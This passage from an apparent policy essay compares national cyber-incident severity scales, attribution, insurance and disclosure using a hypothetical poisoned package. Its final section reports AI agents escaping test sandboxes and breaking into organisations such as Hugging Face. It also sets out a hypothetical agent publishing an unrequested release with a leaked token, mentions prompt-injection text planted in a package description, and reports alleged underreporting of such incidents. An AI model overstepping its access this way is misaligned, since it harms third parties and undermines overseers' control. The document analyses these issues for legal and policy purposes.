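EU law has no severity scale of this kind. NIS2 defines a "large-scale cybersecurity incident" as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or that has a significant impact on at least two member states. EU-CyCLONe, a network of national crisis authorities, coordinates the response to such incidents, while each government keeps control of its own national security. In June 2025 the EU's governments adopted a blueprint for cyber crises, a non-binding recommendation that describes who does what at the technical, operational and political levels.

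National response teams in Europe often sort incidents by type as well, such as fraud, intrusion or malicious code. According to Cyber Policy Portal, many combine these types with a severity scale, and one government said the British categories had influenced its own. A type label wouldn't help much with tallydesk 2.4.1, because it was malicious code, an intrusion and a theft of information.

China's reporting measures, which came into force on 1 November 2025, have four levels: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. They rely on numbers more than the Western scales do. An incident is relatively major if it involves the theft of personal data on more than 1 million people or direct financial losses of more than 5 million yuan. The thresholds rise to 10 million people or 20 million yuan for a major incident, and to 100 million people or 100 million yuan for a particularly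 major one. Other thresholds concern how long infrastructure is out of action and how many people lose water, power or transport. Data theft can also raise an incident's grade if the loss of the data threatens national security.

The Chinese grade mainly determines how quickly an incident must be reported. If an incident is graded "relatively major" or worse, an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report it to its supervising department and the police, and most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. Those authorities must quickly report incidents at the two highest levels to Beijing. Using numerical thresholds makes grading fast and hard to dispute, but it also gives operators a reason to estimate their losses at just under 5 million yuan, the threshold for a relatively major incident.

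### One compromise on four scales

Suppose 300 organisations install tallydesk 2.4.1 before the registry removes it. One is a hospital, which loses the bills of 4,000 patients but keeps treating people. Another is a defence contractor, which loses some unclassified drawings and a password for its office network. Nobody knows who the attacker is.

Under the American factors, the incident seems to be Level 2, because harm to national security is possible but not yet likely. Services are unaffected, the attacker has taken private and proprietary information, the activity is on ordinary business networks, and recovery looks predictable. In Britain, the risk to two large organisations suggests category 4. In Europe, the incident does not count as a crisis. In China, each operator grades its own incident, and most would grade theirs as "general".

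The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the rest of the case the same. Officials could reasonably disagree with some of the grades, which are judgments based on the published definitions.

| Facts | United States | United Kingdom | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 organisations, attacker unknown | Level 2 | Category 4 | Below the threshold | General |
| A state attacker is confirmed | Level 3 if it wanted the drawings | Category 4, or 3 if the risk to government now looks considerable | Below the threshold | General |
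| 30,000 organisations are affected | Level 3 | Category 3, or 2 if the economy suffers seriously | Above it if two member states suffer significantly | General for most operators |
| A grid operator loses control | Level 4, or 5 if wide areas may lose power | Category 2, or 1 if the disruption lasts and the consequences are severe | Above it if the state can't cope or a neighbour is badly affected | Relatively major or higher, depending on the length of the outage and the number of people |

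Confirming that a state was behind the attack has the least effect on the grade. It changes only one of the eight American factors, and the grade for that factor still depends on what the attacker wanted. If the attacker was a North Korean thief looking for cryptocurrency, the incident would probably stay at level 2. The British definitions don't mention attackers, although learning that a foreign intelligence service was responsible would probably change the NCSC's view of the risk.

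The jump to 30,000 organisations shows a gap in the American formula. CISA asks agencies how many systems, records and users an incident affects, but those numbers are not among the eight factors and could influence the score only indirectly. The rise to level 3 in the table therefore depends on the directive's wording about groups of related incidents, and on somebody's judgment that 30,000 small thefts will do demonstrable harm to the economy.

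Losing control of the power grid raises an incident's grade on almost every severity scale, whoever the attacker is. Of the three triggers for a national-security response, these scales best reflect the importance of the target. They barely account for distrust of a supplier, because a supplier that has done nothing yet has caused no incident to grade.

### Grading before the facts are in

Responders would have to grade tallydesk on the first morning, when they might know of only three of its 300 victims. Early counts can be even further off. Kapko (2026), in *The long tail of Clop’s PTC hack is just beginning to emerge*, reported that the extortion group Clop probably began exploiting a flaw in PTC's product-management software in June, a month before it sent its victims threatening emails. Responders apparently had nothing to grade during that month, and the full effects were still emerging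 in mid-August.

Supporters of grading can answer that the first grade can be provisional. CISA already tells agencies to send their best estimate and update it later. Dale Peterson's *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (2026) proposes something similar for attacks on operational technology, the computers that control machinery. Specialists would vote online on a score from 0 to 10, publish it within 12 hours of the first report and revise it as they learned more. Peterson wants to stop minor incidents from sounding like disasters, but he says the victims and their sector will need more detail than one number.

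A grade can be corrected only if investigators keep looking, and the grade helps decide how many of them do, so a low first grade can delay the discoveries that would have raised it. Britain's scale is vulnerable to this problem because it puts "preliminary indications" of activity against the government in category 5, where the police lead. A careful spy may leave no other evidence. The NCSC can regrade a case when it learns more, and it may well treat a strange login at a ministry more seriously than the definition implies.

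One easy remedy would be to give every provisional grade a deadline and a short list of questions. For tallydesk, responders might ask whether any utility had installed version 2.4.1, whether anyone had used the stolen keys, and whether the same web address had appeared in other attacks. A "yes" to any question would prompt a new grade. If nobody had answered the questions by Friday's deadline, the case would go to someone with better access to logs or intelligence, even if nothing worse had happened.

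### Stolen access that nobody has used

A second objection is that severity scales measure disruption better than they measure the theft of credentials. In August 2026 American officials disrupted QTFY, the China-linked group described in the FBI and NSA advisory. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reported that attackers with Chinese government funding had been in highly sensitive networks for more than eight years before anyone noticed. No scale could have graded the intrusions before they were discovered, and a national-security framing wouldn't have revealed them either. A scale should be judged by how it would grade such an intrusion on the day of discovery, when every service is still running.

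Such a case would not meet China's thresholds for outages and financial losses, so it could qualify only under the clause on data that threatens national security. The American system handles it better than the objection suggests. CISA's list of information impacts places the theft of core credentials immediately before the destruction of a critical system, at what appears to be the severe end. The British definitions count "considerable risk" as well as actual damage.

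The remaining difficulty is recognising which stolen keys are important. The tallydesk user that did a water utility's billing would probably report losing a few passwords from an office computer. Only somebody who knew what those passwords opened would treat them as credentials for a critical system. This mistake is easier to make with agents, because companies give them many keys and don't always record what each key opens. Before an attack, a company could list its agents' keys and mark those that open another organisation's systems. If it were attacked, it could send the list with its first report, so that the grade would reflect what the thief could do next.

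### Many small thefts, one campaign

A company that lost one cloud key to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the LiteLLM and Bitwarden compromises, would have rated its own incident low-severity, perhaps correctly. But the keys stolen across the whole series of attacks were worth far more together.

Directive 41 allows for this by counting related incidents together, and it makes linking them part of the FBI's job. *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting* (Conard, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, describes a method that gives each affected organisation a score, and officials can combine the scores to measure the whole incident. Conard was writing about how governments should use the reports they require from infrastructure operators, but the approach would also suit tallydesk, where the total would rise as victims came forward.

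Simply adding up the severity scores would be misleading, though. If a stolen office password scored 1 and a grid operator's loss of control scored 100, then 300 stolen passwords would outrank a blackout. Officials would need to look at the total, the worst single case, and whether the victims had something in common. Password thefts from 300 florists are a matter for the police, but if 40 of the 300 victims supply the same navy, intelligence officials should be told.

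Officials can't link incidents that nobody reports, and the CIRCIA rule that would require many of the reports is not yet in force. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025), a paper on how to tell whether cybersecurity policy works, recommended that existing reporting rules require consistent measures of harm, updated over time. It also recommended that one federal body collect and publish the results. These changes would help officials grade incidents, but a body that publishes statistics may be too slow to spot a campaign in its first week.

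Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which is outside government and separate from the NCSC, grades events from 1 to 5 by the people affected and the financial damage, according to IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). It put the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at category 3, with an estimated cost of £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. Most of those were suppliers, dealers and other local businesses that were not attacked themselves. The centre published its estimate in October, well over a month after the attack began, which is soon enough for insurers but too late to decide who leads the response.

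### What a grade doesn't control

A threshold would protect suppliers like Mira only if the law made the use of exceptional powers depend on it. None of the scales described here does that. The US defence department excluded Anthropic under FASCSA without any incident to grade, and it could do the same to a company whose worst incident was at level 1. Cyber Policy Portal says that guidance on a national system can specify what triggers each grade, which organisation responds and how, and how often the government reviews the system. The British table does much of this. A full version of the third view would also specify which powers the government cannot use below a given level.

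With that addition, an agency that wanted to use an emergency power would have a reason to call a medium incident high, while an embarrassed victim would want a lower grade. American rules already let a federal agency decide whether its own incident is "major", which means it must tell Congress within seven days. CISA only suggests that label, when its own rating reaches level 3. A better rule would have the grade assigned by a body that neither suffered the attack nor wanted the powers, and would require that body to publish its reasons once the danger had passed.

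### Reviewing the grade afterwards

The United States created a body that could have checked such decisions, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after SolarWinds, and it began work in February 2022 with members from government and industry. It was loosely modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Biden ordered the board to begin with the events that had led to the SolarWinds coordination group, but its first report was about a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging program. The board never published a review of SolarWinds, the case most similar to a poisoned tool server.

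Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, describes two later reports, one on Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large companies with simple methods, and one on China's 2023 theft of senior officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene helped set up the board and later served on it, so he has an interest in its reputation, but Microsoft's response is publicly documented.

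The board had started its fourth review, which covered the Chinese group Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telecoms companies, when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. In a memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, the department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Four Democratic senators asked the department to revive the board, according to MeriTalk. The administration had appointed no new members when Greene wrote in September 2025, but it had kept the order that created the board, so it could restart the board without a new law.

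Greene would change the board before restarting it. He thinks it should wait until an incident is over to begin a review, because reviews distract responders. During the Salt Typhoon response, companies feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the board, and they were more comfortable sharing sensitive details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. He recommends moving the board's staff out of CISA and giving the board a limited power to demand evidence. Provisional grades could raise the same fear, since victims may withhold facts that responders need if they expect them to appear in a public report.

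Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency can review a significant or large-scale incident at the request of the European Commission or EU-CyCLONe. The member state concerned must agree, so a government can block a review that might embarrass it.

Greene also wants the board to review only incidents with serious, systemic effects, and to skip hacking groups that private researchers already understand. This makes sense for a small board with busy members. But it would exclude most poisoned packages, including any that responders had graded too low, so nobody would find out how often that happens. To find these errors, a reviewer would have to take a random sample of level 1 and 2 incidents some months later, check whether anyone had used the stolen keys since, and compare the result with the original grade.

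## Where the views part: attribution, shared dependence, secrecy and intent

Under all three views, the response to a compromise like tallydesk 2.4.1 starts with the registry removing the release and its users revoking their keys. The dispute is about what happens next, and much of it depends on beliefs that someone could check, such as whether officials can identify an attacker in time or whether victims are better off when a government blames a foreign state. Break-ins that an AI agent carried out without anyone ordering them are harder to classify because the law on them is unsettled.

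### How long attribution takes

If the case for a national-security response depends on who the attacker is, officials must be able to identify the attacker in time to shape the response. The ordinary cybersecurity approach assumes that victims lose little if the attacker is never identified. People who would grade incidents by their effects can wait for an identification, but they may give a low grade to espionage that causes little visible damage and assign too few investigators to it.

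Three earlier supply-chain attacks give a rough idea of the delay. NotPetya was destructive malware that spread in 2017 from a poisoned update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The other two are the Russian attack through SolarWinds' software and the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils.

| Attack | Public discovery | First official to name a suspect | Formal US attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
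| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 4 days later (Ukraine's security service) | 233 days later |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 5 days later (the US secretary of state) | 123 days later |
| XZ Utils | 29 March 2024 | None known | None known after 981 days |

The early statements about who was responsible were not a firm basis for action. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia for the SolarWinds attack in a radio interview, and the next day President Trump suggested it might have been China. The agencies judged the attack "likely Russian" 18 days after the interview.

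NotPetya did most of its damage on the first day, so even much faster attribution would not have helped most of its victims. The SolarWinds attackers, by contrast, began sending out poisoned updates in the spring of 2020, and responders were still looking for them in victims' networks in 2021. Even a tentative attribution could have helped in that case, because an investigator who suspects a foreign intelligence service knows to look for quiet copying of emails.

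The xz case shows that defenders can do a lot without knowing who is behind an attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. The day he published his findings, CISA advised users to return to an earlier version. Many researchers suspect that a state was behind the "Jia Tan" account because the operation took such patience, but that is weak evidence of who sponsored it.

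These are three of the most closely studied attacks, so attribution in ordinary cases probably takes longer or never happens. But the public dates overstate how long governments take to identify the attacker. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had privately blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya in November 2017. The White House publicly blamed Russia in February 2018.

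The disagreement therefore depends on when analysts first had a usable suspicion of who was responsible, and only the agencies have those dates. They could review about twenty old cases and publish the dates, along with whether the suspicion changed what responders did. If it usually came in the first week and led responders to victims they would otherwise have missed, that would be a strong reason to involve intelligence agencies early. If it usually took months, officials could still use attribution for sanctions and prosecutions, but it would be a poor way to decide who leads the response.

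### Whether agents spread a compromise further

All software uses popular packages, so the argument from shared dependence holds only if agents make a single compromise more likely to spread from one sector to another. Supporters of ordinary governance must believe that this added risk is small or that the companies concerned can manage it themselves.

Attacks and accidents already spread across sectors without AI agents. M.E.Doc's customers were mostly businesses that paid tax in Ukraine, yet NotPetya crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and disrupted a hospital group in Pennsylvania. It moved through companies' internal networks using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw the NSA had discovered and kept secret. A list of M.E.Doc's users would not have shown where the damage would end up. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed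 about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and delayed hospital appointments.

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped dependencies across npm to measure how much ordinary packages rely on the same few packages and maintainers. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and some popular packages affected more than 100,000 others. The paper concluded that an attacker who controlled a very small number of maintainers' accounts could reach most of the registry.

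Nobody seems to have published a similar map for agents. The available figures count the skills and tool servers in public stores, not how many hospitals or utilities run the same server. The clearest point of concentration is probably the official MCP development kits, because so many tool servers contain them. A poisoned kit could reach far more organisations than a poisoned tallydesk.

It is easy to choose a bad measure here. Suppose that a share $q$ of all organisations use a component, that a sector has $n$ operators, and that each operator chooses independently. The chance that at least one operator in the sector uses the component is

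$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, the chance that at least one operator uses the component is about 95%. A component used by one operator in a hundred will turn up in nearly every large sector, so when an official announces that a compromise "affects all 16 critical sectors", the compromised package may be only modestly popular. It would be more informative to know what share of each sector's operators use the component and what their agents' keys give access to.

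Agents could concentrate users on fewer tools or spread them across more. Models trained on similar text might all choose the same few tools, and the reports of coding agents installing abandoned servers from their training data are some evidence of this. But an agent might also choose an obscure tool that no developer would have considered.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving several models the same hundred tasks in a sandbox, recording what they install, and comparing the results with human developers' choices. A survey of utilities, hospitals and banks would cost more. If the same few components had access to control systems at a large share of utilities, governments would have good reason to protect them as they do other infrastructure. They could pay for maintenance and audits without treating any supplier as an enemy. If the overlap were mostly on office laptops, the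 case for special treatment would be much weaker.

### Who pays when a foreign state is to blame

Blaming a foreign state for a compromise can bring victims expert help and public sympathy, but it can also give their insurers a reason not to pay. People who treat these compromises as a national-security matter have to assume that the help is worth more than the lost insurance cover, while their critics assume the opposite.

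The best-known test is an insurance claim by Merck, the American drug maker. NotPetya damaged about 40,000 of its computers and cost it some $1.4 billion. Merck had property insurance against "all risks", but its insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only where military action was involved and did not cover a cyberattack on a company that sold accounting software. Insurers with about $700 million at stake took the case to the state's supreme court, then settled in January 2024 before the hearing.

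Merck won every ruling but settled only six and a half years after the attack. A company with less money might have accepted a poor offer sooner. Mondelez, the food company, had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over a claim of more than $100 million, and settled in 2022.

Lloyd's of London has since required standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. At a minimum, a policy must exclude attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It must also set out how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. Model clauses from the London market let them consider any reasonable evidence, which may include an official attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers are.

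Under that minimum wording, a hospital would probably still be covered if a foreign service used tallydesk to steal 4,000 hospital bills, but it might not be if the service used tallydesk to black out a region. Victims could therefore lose their insurance in the attacks that cost them most. This is also a problem for people who want to grade incidents by severity, because an insurer could cite a published grade of "emergency" as evidence that the state could not function. The insurer could still do this if the grade left out the attacker's name.

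Attributing an attack to a state doesn't protect the supplier from regulators. In October 2023, two and a half years after the US government blamed Russia for the SolarWinds compromise, the SEC sued the company and its security chief over what the company had told investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

Insurers could do most to settle this disagreement by publishing how many claims they have refused, reduced or delayed after an official attribution. There seem to be no public figures now. The few disputes that reached court involve very large companies and old policies, so they are a poor guide to how insurers would treat a billing contractor with a 2026 policy. Legislators could also make the question less important by having the government share the largest losses, as the US government has done for terrorism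 since 2002.

### Keeping a weakness quiet

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They believe the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum cryptography standards, which rest on different mathematics.

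That is a reasonable use of secrecy, but a poor precedent for poisoned packages. The companies found a weakness that has always been in the mathematics, and the statement does not describe anyone exploiting it. Publishing the method could teach it to people who don't yet know it, whereas the attacker who poisoned tallydesk would learn little from a warning about version 2.4.1.

The remedies also differ. An organisation can move to the new standards without learning how the attack on the old ones works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Tallydesk's users, by contrast, can't protect themselves without the version number.

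Withholding so much still has drawbacks. A bank with a thousand systems to change would want to know which to change first. Software publishers use cryptographic signatures to prove that updates are genuine, so a practical attack on a signature scheme could let someone pass off a fake update as genuine. The companies have not said whether their findings affect signatures. Without the discovery dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it called on 2 December for a faster move, which matters to anyone who shares Matthew Guariglia's worry about agencies keeping flaws secret to use them for surveillance.

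The companies' best argument for looking for such weaknesses is that others will find them anyway. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But if she is right, secrecy gives defenders only a head start, and nobody outside can say how long it will last.

Once the migration is well advanced, the companies and the government could publish the dates and say whether anyone had used the weaknesses in the meantime. For actual compromises, agencies could publish a similar record of each delayed warning, showing when they learned of the malicious release, when they told its users, how many more organisations it reached in between, and what the delay achieved. Supporters of secrecy currently ask the public to take its benefits on trust, and their argument would be stronger with a few cases in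 which waiting a week to warn users led investigators to the attacker and did the victims little harm.

### When nobody ordered the break-in

Suppose a coding agent working for one of Mira's users gets stuck on a bug in tallydesk. It finds her publishing token in a public log, writes a fix and uploads it as version 2.4.2 without asking anyone. The fix accidentally exposes customers' keys. Something like the first half of this has already happened, in the OpenAI agents' uploads to RubyGems.

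The registry and the victims would have to respond exactly as they did after version 2.4.1. A severity scale would also work much as before, because it measures effects. It is harder to say who has done wrong and whether the state should treat the event as an attack, a crime or an industrial accident.

#### What American hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. In the text on GovInfo, the clauses most likely to apply combine different mental-state requirements for getting into a computer and for the harm that follows.

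| Clause | What the person must do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | The person obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss, even if accidental |

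Every route requires that someone intended either the access or the damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that the recklessness clause could still apply to an AI company. A company that gives a capable model hacking tasks, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet is arguably disregarding a known risk. They cite the 1991 appeal decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him.

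The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues, in what seems the better reading of the statute, that recklessness about damage matters only after intentional access, and that no defendant in these cases intended the access. Morris is a weak comparison for the same reason. He meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how much trouble it would cause, whereas OpenAI's staff, as far as anyone has shown, didn't mean their agents to enter Hugging Face.

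The recklessness clause also may not cover merely copying a file, because the act defines "damage" as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Cohen and colleagues see a second route in victims' right to sue for compensation under the act, but victims must first show a violation, and the act bars suits for the negligent design of software.

Experts disagree about how firm the intent requirement is. In an interview for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue a charge under the act as it stands. The department's rules require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, answered that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly plead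 ignorance. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that the reports on Hugging Face would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Ohm's substitution assumes the point in dispute, because an employee can intend a break-in and that intent can be attributed to the employer. Kajunju's argument is more promising. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is not the same as intending a particular escape, but a jury might see little difference after several escapes.

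On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that a customer who sends the agent to Amazon is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. That reasoning protects developers whose customers direct the agent, but it helps OpenAI less because OpenAI was running its own agents. As Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out, a person does the accessing, and the remaining difficulty is working out which person.

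The Hugging Face case involved an unintended intrusion, but the ruling could also make it unclear whether a deliberate attack counts as an intrusion. If a thief plants a sentence in tallydesk's description and a company's agent then copies its own mailbox, the company's staff are the ones using the agent, and the agent has permission to read the mail. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes planted text of this kind as a gap in cybercrime law. Prosecutors would probably look for another charge, such as fraud.

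Techdirt also repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might be more willing to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company or had hit critical infrastructure. If so, officials would be applying two of the national-security triggers within ordinary criminal law. An attack on critical infrastructure can justify more urgency, but the developer's nationality does not show whether anyone ordered the break-in.

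#### The December hearing

In the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), two subcommittees met jointly on 2 December to discuss incidents like these. The speakers disagreed mainly about whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said that companies able to build models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they run (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). He said they could not use the excuse that a model was too strong to control if they had left gaps in their own defences. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wanted mandatory pre-release testing for dangerous hacking abilities, reporting of serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators.

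Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He also doubted that a rule that took two or three years to write would still fit the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, agreed that existing law should come first. But he said that people at the companies had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law could require them to take reasonable care.

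The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Chilson, its former chief technologist, wanted it to do more. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Chilson accepted that a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks might be necessary if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes.

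Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology was more concerned with what the government doesn't know. He said that until the CIRCIA rule is in force, officials will see incidents at private companies only through a "soda straw". He also wanted the government to help organisations that can't afford to respond to attacks. In his written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he called on Congress to strengthen the country's institutions.

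At least part of the answer to Burlison's question is that the CFAA is inadequate for a break-in that no person intended, unless the courts interpret it broadly. That doesn't prove that Congress should follow Senator Josh Hawley's suggestion and make such break-ins a crime. Developers know more than anyone about what their agents did, and the threat of prosecution would give them a reason not to look. Anthropic reviewed old test records and found that its own models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

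That last detail also shows a gap in Leiserson's remedy. CIRCIA places the duty to report on the victim, and a victim can't report a break-in it hasn't detected. In this case, a duty on the company whose agents caused the incident would have been more useful. Plummer's proposal comes closer to that, as does the incident-reporting law that Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*. Thallam blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented.

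None of these five speakers, as reported, proposed handing such incidents to intelligence agencies. Frost and Plummer wanted stricter ordinary governance, Burlison and Chilson wanted officials to enforce the rules they already had, and Leiserson wanted better information and more help for victims.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids the intent problem because the state doesn't need to show that the company wanted its agents to attack anyone. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the nuisance claim, he argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state aims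 to show that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the complaint puts it (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap bears on whether the company misled people. For foreseeability, the dates matter more than the total. Forty escapes would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another only if they happened before July.

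OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. His first point may hurt OpenAI, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable if every major developer has identified it.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have often counted misled customers instead, which could produce a far larger sum. The orders Bonta wants could matter more than the fines, since they would require OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them.

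The suit also shows that calling an incident an "attack" does little to settle whether it is a national-security matter. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any packages or other customer-facing models, Xinhua reports. So this was a break-in at a supplier that did not become a supply-chain compromise. If the agents had altered a popular model file, the case for federal help would have been much stronger, even if everyone's intentions had been the same.

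People who favour a national-security response could argue that a company's loss of control over hundreds of hacking agents is itself a danger to the state, whatever the agents did this time. Defenders of ordinary governance would answer that inspectors, courts and insurers already deal with other dangerous operations, such as explosives factories. The case for ordinary governance looks stronger so far, because the failures were in sandboxes, credentials and monitoring, which an inspector can check. It would look much weaker if an agent got into a power grid's controls and its developer could not stop it.

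Evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew before the July test would narrow the dispute over intent, and it may come out in the California court if the case goes far enough. It would also help to know whether agents keep escaping from environments that meet the established standards. If they do, "reasonable care" will no longer be an adequate rule, and legislators will have to decide whether some tests are too dangerous for a private company to run on its own.
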